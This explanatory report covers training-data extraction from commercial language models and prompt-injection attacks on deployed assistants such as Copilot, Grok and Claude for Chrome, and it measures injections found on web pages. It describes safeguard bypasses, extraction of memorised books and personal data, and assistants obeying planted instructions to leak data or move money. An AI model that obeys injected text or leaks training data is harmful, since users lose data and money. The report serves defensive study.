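A hospital may pay to use a technology company's trained language model rather than train its own. It then has no say in whether the company added noise or removed duplicates, and it usually can't find out how much the model memorised. Researchers outside the company can only query the model and look for training data in its answers.

### Evidence without the training data

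Commercial models are harder to test than open ones. Their developers keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't search it to check whether a model copied an output. Developers also train the models to hold conversations and refuse certain requests, which makes them unlikely to continue a piece of text as the 50-token test requires. Some services filter out long copies of published works. A company may also fix a weakness or withdraw a model before anyone else can repeat the experiment.

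When training data is secret, researchers look for copied passages that are too long to be coincidences. Even if a model could guess each token of an unfamiliar passage correctly half the time, it would get 50 in a row right only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues checked this reasoning by comparing a large training dataset with news articles written after its release. Leaving aside direct quotations, they found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens. To be safe, they doubled this and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

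The researchers matched the outputs against a nine-terabyte dataset that combined several public collections of web text. This method misses anything the model learned from pages outside the dataset. Of 494 outputs that the researchers also searched for by hand on Google, 150 appeared on the web almost word for word, but only 70 were in the dataset.

Researchers can also check the method by trying it on a book published after the models' training ended. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed Ahmed and three co-authors used a novel published on 31 July 2025, at least six months after the training cutoffs of the four models they tested. None of the models could continue its opening, as expected if the method detects only memorised text. However, they tried only one book, and because the attempt failed at the first step, it didn't test how their scoring would treat a long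 imitation.

These tests are good at showing that a commercial model has memorised something, but poor at finding the leaks that would hurt patients most. Researchers can confirm a leak only if they find the same text somewhere else, which usually means that the text is public. If a model reproduced a private hospital letter, an outsider couldn't tell it from an invented one. A phone number or a diagnosis is also much shorter than the 50-token match that the tests require.

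### What ChatGPT revealed in 2023

Nasr and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. They gave it random snippets of text to continue and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a passage copied from their web dataset, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that wasn't built for conversation, so GPT-3.5 Turbo looked safe at first.

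The researchers then found a repetitive request that made the model stop writing like a chatbot and produce text resembling assorted web pages. Most of it was nonsense, but passages copied from its training data appeared about 150 times as often as before. For $200 in fees, the researchers obtained more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, computer code and the exact address of a bitcoin account.

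The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, then looked these up in the web dataset. They found memorised personal details in 16.9% of the outputs. When an output seemed to contain such details, they were genuine 85.8% of the time.

The 16.9% amounts to about 2,500 outputs, not necessarily 2,500 victims. The paper refers to personal information about dozens of individuals, and its categories include fax numbers and web addresses, many of which probably belonged to organisations. The percentage describes what the attack produced, so it isn't the chance that an ordinary ChatGPT conversation would reveal somebody's address. The researchers confirmed each detail by finding it in web data, so all of the confirmed details had already been online.

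Nobody knows how much more training data a larger budget would have extracted from ChatGPT. A statistical estimate based on how often the same passages recurred put the minimum at 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. The researchers thought the real number was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but this assumes that ChatGPT would have kept producing new passages as a much smaller open model did.

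A follow-up experiment is probably the most useful result for anyone who tests models. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to continue. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had produced all of them during the attack. The related model that wasn't built for conversation completed 75%. A company that relied on this standard test would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised very little.

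The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and published it on 28 November. By then the company had blocked it. ChatGPT refused the request when reporters tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. According to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*, ChatGPT also began to flag such requests as violations of its rules. The attack had never worked on the other commercial models the researchers tried.

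*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, points out that blocking one request doesn't remove the memorised text, which a different attack might still reach. The researchers later found such an attack, which used fine-tuning to turn a chatbot back into a program that simply continues text. It is one of two attacks reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

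### Thirteen books and four models

The longest passage extracted from ChatGPT was a website's terms of service. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether four newer commercial models would reproduce entire books. They used thirteen books, eleven of which were still in copyright in the United States. They chose most of the thirteen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of their text.

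The researchers gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of its text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

The outputs contained small errors and omissions, so demanding an exact copy of a whole book would have been too strict. The researchers instead calculated near-verbatim recall:

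near-verbatim recall = words of the book recovered in long, nearly exact passages / words in the book

A program first finds runs of words that appear in both the model's output and the book. It joins runs separated by a word or two and discards any still shorter than 20 words. It then joins runs separated by up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. For example, if a model gets 90 words right, one wrong and the next 60 right, the program counts 150 recovered words, but it ignores an isolated run of 80 correct words.

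The measure tends to understate copying, partly because it can miss passages that the model produces in the wrong order. It does seem to distinguish copying from imitation. GPT-4.1's long continuation of *A Game of Thrones*, which had the right characters and events but different wording, scored zero. But the measure doesn't penalise extra text. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5% even though it repeated long stretches of the novel.

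The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover the repeated requests for more text but not the initial attempts to get a model started.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost | Requests for more text | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | 480 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | 171 | 9,070 |
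| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | 52 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | 31 | 821 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most runs on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and none of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was still about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced was about 3,700.

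The researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking of the models, because they adjusted the settings separately for each model and mainly reported the run that recovered the most. For Gemini, changing two settings greatly affected how much of the same book they recovered. GPT-4.1 scored low mostly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, so the model had memorised more than its 4.0% score indicates.

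As with the open models, results for famous books give almost no indication of how often a commercial model would reproduce a private record. An attacker who wanted a patient's letter would also need to know how it begins. The experiment does show that the safeguards of all four products could fail to stop text the model had memorised, whatever that text was.

The researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product. The researchers don't claim to have caused this, and companies routinely retire old models. On 9 December, after the usual 90-day disclosure period, the researchers' method still worked on some of the systems.

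### Fine-tuning through public services

Several companies let customers fine-tune a commercial model on their own examples without seeing its weights. A hospital might do this to teach a model the style of its discharge letters. Fine-tuning can undo some of the training that keeps memorised text out of a model's answers.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their providers' services, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through a separate service. They trained the models to expand scene summaries into full prose, as a company that sells writing software might legitimately do. They then gave the models summaries of scenes from other books and checked whether the prose matched the originals. They tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

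Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote scenes that fitted the summaries but never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single copied passages of more than 460 words. The choice of author for fine-tuning made little difference. Training the models on Haruki Murakami's novels led them to reproduce text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors.

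The 85–90% figure isn't comparable with near-verbatim recall, because Liu and colleagues generated 100 versions of each scene and counted every word of the book that fell within a match of at least five words in any version. Many five-word phrases, such as "at the end of the", occur in almost any novel. When models trained on one author wrote scenes by another, average coverage was 48.5%, but over three-quarters of that came from matches of fewer than ten words. Matches of more than 50 words made up only 5.6% of the coverage, or roughly 3% of a typical book. Long matches covered much more of a few books, including 69% of *Coraline* with GPT-4o.

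Two more experiments suggest that fine-tuning brings out text that the model had already memorised. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, led models to reproduce about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did, whereas fine-tuning on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little. If the task itself had taught the models to guess an author's wording, the machine-written stories should have worked too. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 405B, using the versions its developer published before and after chatbot training. The earlier version readily reproduced books, the chatbot version hardly did, and fine-tuning the chatbot on Murakami restored most of the copying.

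The attack needs a fairly detailed summary of every scene, so it is mainly useful to someone who already has the book. It is less directly relevant to privacy, but Liu and colleagues cite two other studies that found a similar effect after fine-tuning on data containing personal details. If that holds for commercial models, a hospital that fine-tunes one on notes full of names and phone numbers could make the model more likely to output other people's details from its original training data. The hospital's own patients face the more familiar risk that the model memorises the notes.

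### Passwords and personal details

Programmers sometimes leave API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to online services, in code that they publish. A model trained on that code can memorise a key, and a coding assistant built on the model might suggest it to a stranger. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports extracting API keys from commercial platforms.

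Keys are good test material because they are long random strings that a model can't infer from context. A model can still invent a string that looks like a key, and the most direct way to check whether a key is real is to try it. The researchers responsibly masked the keys and didn't try any of them, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have worked. Owners can also cancel and replace leaked keys, unlike leaked medical diagnoses.

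*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found that birthdays, email addresses and home addresses were particularly prone to leak from current language models. The harm depends on whose details leak. Leaking a nurse's home address is more harmful than leaking a film star's birthday, which is already public.

The models in the ChatGPT and book experiments all came out before 2026, so the shares of text recovered from them can't be applied to products a hospital would buy now. Newer models may have better filters, but they may also have memorised more.

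### What the courts have decided

Most of the legal consequences so far concern copyright. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) observes that machine-learning researchers studied memorisation long before commercial training on copyrighted works made it a legal question. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. These statements reasonably describe what happens to most text, but the extraction experiments make them hard to defend for every book.

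In June 2025, US judges ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, though both rulings had limits. As Ahmed and colleagues note, both judges also remarked that the authors who sued had not produced convincing evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books. The tests on Claude and the other three models began about two months later.

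It isn't clear how much those tests would have changed the rulings in the companies' favour. Liu and colleagues argue that these rulings depended partly on the companies having adequate measures to prevent copying, and that extraction undermines that premise. But a court may treat text obtained by bypassing safeguards differently from text that any customer could get by asking. Ahmed and colleagues concede that there are easier ways to pirate a book than to spend more than $100 extracting it. Authors also have to show that their own work was copied, so a model's ability to reproduce *Harry Potter* doesn't help the novelist who wrote *Sandman Slim*, which Llama 3.1 70B had barely memorised.

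GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced large parts of nine well-known German songs when users simply asked about them. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the Munich court largely ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters by attributing altered lyrics to them. The court held that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and the lyrics memorised in the model infringed copyright. It also decided that a German exception for text and data mining did not apply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

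The court recognised that developers can't easily remove what a model has learned, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that companies may need output filters, licences or retraining to comply. A filter would affect only the model's answers and leave the copy that the court found in the weights. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

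By then the same court had gone further in a case against the AI music company Suno. On 31 July 2026, it ordered Suno to stop storing six songs in its model's parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany, as PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports. The judges had heard some of the research on extraction. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which doesn't preserve a recording exactly but is still a copy of it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that the decision contradicts a UK ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

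In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on when a model contains personal data under European privacy law. In the Board's view, a developer who trained a model on personal data can call it anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting anyone's data from it or obtaining that data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

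This standard is demanding because it applies to each person in the training data, so a low average extraction rate isn't enough. The model that regenerated 3,192 identifying details from Yale New Haven Health records would almost certainly fail it. A European hospital with a similar model would have to treat the model's weights as patient data and restrict who can copy them, even if the hospital had deleted the original notes.

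## Reported leaks and hijacked outputs in deployed assistants

The extraction tests went after text stored in a model's weights. The leaks that security researchers report in working assistants mostly involve data the assistant can reach while it runs, such as emails, files and earlier chats. Some of these reports describe a theft, and others describe something a researcher managed to do to a test account. Three grades help to keep them apart:

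- **Demonstration:** a researcher made the attack work on a live product.
- **Seen in use:** somebody aimed the attack at real users, whether or not it worked.
- **Confirmed victims:** the attack worked, and the provider, the victims or the authorities acknowledge that somebody lost data, money or control of a system.

The grades measure the evidence of harm, not the amount of harm. A flaw shown only in a demonstration may have put millions of people at risk, while an attack with confirmed victims may have done them very little harm.

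### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An assistant with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the private data, and send it to the attacker.

A hospital assistant can easily end up with access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. It reads patients' charts, and it also reads referral letters that anyone could have written. The way to send data out may be less obvious than an email tool. If the assistant can load an image from a web address, that address can contain stolen text, which the request delivers to whoever runs the server.

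Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but not necessarily other harms. For example, an assistant with no way to send anything out can still write a false summary.

Willison lists 17 products and features in which people found such leaks between April 2023 and June 2025, from companies that include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. This stops the theft but leaves the model just as likely to follow planted instructions. It also doesn't protect customers who connect tools from several suppliers, because one tool may provide access to private data and another a way to send it out. Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks and advises these customers to avoid the combination altogether.

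### Demonstrations on live products

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that the group called EchoLeak. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that an attacker could get instructions into Copilot that made it find private data and put that data in a web address leading to the attacker's server. Copilot therefore had all three parts of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's instructions, and a way to send data out.

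Microsoft had fixed the EchoLeak flaw by June 2025. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything. The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) also lists exploitation as "none", which the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered three days after the disclosure. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration rather than a known attack. Microsoft runs the service and is in the best position to know whether anyone used the flaw, but it also has an interest in reporting that nobody did.

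In August 2026 the security company Varonis published another attack on Copilot, called CoSnitch, which it developed partly by questioning Copilot about itself. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that the attack made Copilot send out a password from the user's inbox. Copilot could read the inbox, accepted input prepared by the attacker, and could pass on what it found. The attack also used a web page to plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that these instructions survived a password change. Unlike most planted instructions, they would also have remained after the user closed the page.

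Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch about eight months later. Accounts differ on which version of Copilot was affected. An advisory from the United Nations University (UNU) says the flaw affected only the personal version. Ars Technica describes an attack on the enterprise version, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) names both. Whether the enterprise version was affected is the most important detail for a hospital, which would be using that version.

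In the same week, the security company Adversa AI demonstrated an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. When the victim asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains disguised instructions, Grok opens an outside web address and sends it information about the user. The test leaked the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier, and the prompts from that conversation, according to *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* by Gridinsoft, another security company. Gridinsoft stresses that this was a controlled test and not a confirmed breach.

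Adversa reported the problem to xAI on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Gridinsoft found no public confirmation of a fix. xAI had received similar reports before. In December 2024, Willison noted in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that the company had closed a researcher's reports of data leaks as "Informational".

Given these cases, Willison's remark that the fixes were prompt seems somewhat generous. EchoLeak, which is on the list of 17, was reported in January, and its fix reached customers by June.

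The trifecta fits some attacks less well. In July 2026 four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one against Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic product that operates a web browser for its user. Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude had access to private data, but the attacker didn't need to plant any text for it to read. The attack worked because the product didn't check whether the click was real, though the victim would first have to install the malicious extension. Manifold rated the flaw as more serious for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

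### Attacks seen in use

Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, sent instructions to its customers' AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 a developer's agent was making ordinary queries through the company's official tool when it began to receive long error messages written for an AI. In these messages, the company asked for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's instructions, none of which were needed for the queries.

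The agent ran on the developer's computer, where it could read local files and connect to the internet. The attack also needed a reply from the developer's own cloud provider, which most people would have regarded as trusted content. A hospital listing its untrusted sources would probably leave out its suppliers.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that the messages were its own. It described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and said it would stop returning such countermeasures as prompts. A high request rate doesn't explain why the developer later got the same message after a single request. The developer sent nothing back, and there is no sign that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data. The case therefore counts as seen in use, with no confirmed victims.

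Criminals have also tried prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents. Both reports are good evidence of intent, but an email that contains hidden instructions doesn't show that any assistant followed them.

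### Attacks with confirmed victims

The largest confirmed case in this section involves Instagram. On 1 June 2026, the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that people had used Meta's AI support assistant to take over accounts. They briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. A video from the hackers appeared to show the chatbot linking another person's account to a new email address, then sending a password-reset code to that address.

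The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it about six weeks later, on 31 May. The intruders could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, but Meta doesn't know what they did read. It switched off the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users choose new passwords. Meta calls its Nebraska figure of 37 people an upper bound because some account owners may have reset their own passwords. The overall total is presumably an upper bound for the same reason.

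It is debatable whether this was an attack on an AI system. The chatbot had power over private accounts, took instructions from strangers, and could send a reset link to any address, which is close to the trifecta. But Meta says in its letter that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. If so, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have been just as easy to exploit. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security, blames the chatbot more and compares it to human support staff whom a caller can talk into breaking the rules.

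The hackers' video fits either explanation. In both cases, a working check on the address would have stopped the attack, whatever the chatbot agreed to. The hackers said that accounts requiring a second login step were safe.

In February 2026 an attack reached users of Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anybody could submit a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. The agent had no direct access to the passwords Cline uses to publish its software, but it shared storage with an automated process that did. An attacker who took control of the agent could therefore reach the passwords in two steps. A hospital that checks only what its assistant can open directly would miss this kind of route.

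A researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline didn't act until Khan disclosed it publicly on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its passwords, the company deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the password it should have deleted to publish an altered version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads.

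The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that the users hadn't asked for. Cline says that nobody took any user data and that the harm was low. The users were fortunate, since the same access would have let the attacker distribute something much worse. Cline describes the route through the agent as one an attacker could take, and doesn't trace the theft of the password step by step.

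In a third case, in May 2026, an attacker sent Grok a coded message on X, and an automated trading program called Bankrbot then transferred 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency out of a wallet linked to Grok's account. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the units at $150,000–$200,000. The attacker needed neither private data nor a way to send it out, because text from a stranger could trigger a payment. An agent that can spend money or change records can be exploited this way if it also reads untrusted content.

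BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's founder as saying that about 80% of the money came back, which leaves a loss of roughly $30,000–$40,000. It is less clear who lost that money, because the founder said that nobody at xAI managed the wallet and that it was controlled entirely through Grok's account on X.

### Malware detectors and face recognition

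Attacks on deployed AI systems are older than chatbots. In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get malicious software past Cylance, an antivirus product that relied on machine learning. Its researchers added harmless material from a legitimate program to each malicious file, which changed the model's classification but left the file just as dangerous. The method worked on nearly 90% of a sample of 384 malicious files. Cylance disputed that it bypassed the whole product, but released a fix. The attack demonstrated an adversarial example and had no known victims.

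In a 2021 case, prosecutors in Shanghai accused two people of defeating the face-recognition check in a government tax system. They had bought photographs of other people, turned them into moving images, and shown these to the system in place of a live face. They used the identities to issue false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan (about $76 million). The invoices' face value isn't the same as the state's loss, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the loss from Grok's wallet.

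Neither attack fits the trifecta, because neither system held data that the attacker wanted. Each system approved or rejected what it was given, and the attacker needed it to make one wrong decision. Hospitals have such systems too, such as email filters and software that checks insurance claims.

### Ordinary security failures

AI companies also lose data in ways unrelated to how a model works. The table lists three well-known examples alongside the Instagram case. OpenAI itself described the first, the security company Wiz found the second, and the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found the third.

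| Case | Cause | Data within reach | What anyone is known to have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | A software bug | Payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour period | Some users saw the titles of other people's chats |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A database open to the internet | More than a million log entries, including chats | Wiz's researchers looked at some of it |
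| McDonald's hiring chatbot, June 2025 | A very weak password and a second flaw | Records of up to 64 million job applications | The researchers looked at a handful |
| Instagram, April–May 2026 | A missing check behind an AI support tool | Up to 20,225 accounts | Intruders took over some accounts |

Ordinary security failures expose far more data than adversarial attacks do. One unprotected database exposes everyone in it at once, whereas a malicious email typically exposes the mailbox of the person whose assistant reads it.

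But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the largest figures in the table also come from a kind of demonstration. The company behind the hiring chatbot said nobody except the researchers had used the weak password. If we count data that someone could have taken as exposed, EchoLeak exposed the files of a great many organisations, and nobody has published a figure for that.

Confirmed losses would be a better basis for comparing attacks with ordinary failures, but there are few of either kind. Among those from attacks, the Instagram takeovers affected the most people. If Meta is right that the AI tool worked properly, the takeovers count as ordinary failures, and the only confirmed losses from attacks on the models themselves are a few thousand unwanted installations and one cryptocurrency wallet. Ordinary failures have probably exposed more people's data overall, though this rests on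 a handful of well-publicised cases.

*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, describes an experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of decoy login details that existed nowhere else, so any use of either would reveal a leak. Outsiders opened some of the addresses and used some of the decoy logins for Amazon's cloud service.

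Dragos attributes this to break-ins at providers, poor handling of data, and companies that resell access to models and read customers' prompts without permission. None of these requires an attack on a model. The two million figure counts all prompts sent, not just those leaked, so it gives no leak rate. Still, a clinician who pastes a patient's note into an unapproved service risks exposing it, even if the model resists every planted instruction.

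### Why the cases can't be counted

A well-documented case proves that an attack can work on a real product with its safeguards switched on, which an experiment on a research model can't do. A count of such cases is less reliable as evidence of whether attacks are becoming more common or which company's products are safest, because several things distort it.

Security companies find many of the flaws, and alarming discoveries are good publicity for them. In June 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, a flaw in the enterprise version of Copilot that Microsoft had already fixed. It could expose a victim's emails, security codes and files after one click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Varonis called the flaw "critical", while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it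 7.5, or high, because it assumed that the attack needed no action from the victim. A count of critical flaws would therefore include SearchLeak only if it used Varonis's rating.

Incident databases add their own errors. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about AI and uses AI to write its summaries. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) describes Adversa's test as directly linked to harm, including the theft of passwords. Gridinsoft's list of what leaked in that test contains no passwords, and the test had no known victims. A researcher counting harmful incidents in the monitor could easily include this test. The same event may also appear under several headlines. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the wallet theft together, but one report gives the loss as $150,000 and another as around $200,000.

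Providers decide much of what the public learns about these incidents. Publishing a frank account, as Cline did, raises a company's own count, while flaws that are fixed quietly may never be counted. Willison's list contains many products from the largest companies, which may reflect where researchers look more than whose products are weakest.

Victims' silence, unlike publicity, hides harm that did happen. The figure of 20,225 is known largely because US states require companies to report breaches of personal data. Those laws don't cover a wrong answer that exposes nobody's data. Many victims also have no way of knowing that they were attacked. Meta took six weeks to notice that strangers were taking over accounts, and in that case the owners could at least tell something was wrong because they were locked out. If a planted instruction made a hospital's assistant leave an allergy out of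 a summary, any harm to the patient would probably be recorded as a human mistake.

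## How often attacks happen: web scans, company data and surveys

Incident reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. Researchers can avoid this problem by searching for the attackers' text themselves, and the open web is the easiest place to start.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion web pages. A program first picked out pages with typical injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then judged whether each passage fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the program's matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so the first step alone would have been misleading.

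Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as invisible text that tells an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include extra context, and some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them. Others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several attempts to delete the files on a user's computer. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, who rarely used the more advanced methods researchers had already published.

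Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The rise is hard to interpret because Google gives no counts. If the numbers were small, such as 25 cases rising to 33, the increase could easily be chance. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's scan and a report from Forcepoint, which sells security products. It described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted such traps in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the 27,860 matches, they kept 12,075 as real injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in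 every million.

Searches of two services that scan the internet for connected computers found more injections, bringing the total to 15,387. The table shows what the injections were for, and some injections appear in more than one row. A host is roughly a website.

| Aim of the text | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
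| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal which visitors are AI programs | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 theft attempts targeted only the system's own instructions. Most of the other injections seem to come from a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their text. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Only 1.8% came from users' comments or posts, which are the most obvious way for an outsider to add text to a site.

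The number of injections a study finds depends heavily on how it defines an injection. Khodayari and colleagues count any text that functions as an instruction to an AI system, which can include warnings meant to protect AI agents. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opened an article about injections it had seen on the web with an instruction for AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to obey them. Khodayari and colleagues would count this warning as an injection if it contained one of their phrases.

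Older copies of the pages show that at least 8,600 of the 9,676 already contained an injection three months earlier. Even if nobody had removed any injections in the meantime, the number of affected pages would have grown by only about an eighth. That is slower than the 32% growth Google found, but Google measured a later period and counted only malicious cases. A single site owner can also shift such figures considerably. For example, one promotional text appeared on 540 pages of the same host.

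### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 tests. The models followed the injection in 81 tests (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones.

Models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received only the page's plain text, and 1.1% when they received its HTML code. The code often shows that a passage is hidden from human readers, which is a sign that it may be malicious. Rates for the longer formats were low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. In six tests, a model identified the injection as malicious but still followed it.

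The 0.6% for commercial models happens to be close to the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 public contest, but the contestants tailored their text to a particular task, while most of the site owners wrote one fixed line for any program that visited.

These figures suggest that the hospital's assistant would encounter an injection roughly once every four months if it opened 1,000 randomly chosen web pages a day. If it used a commercial model that follows 0.6% of injections, it would follow one about every 55 years, and most of the injections it followed would make it write nonsense rather than leak a chart.

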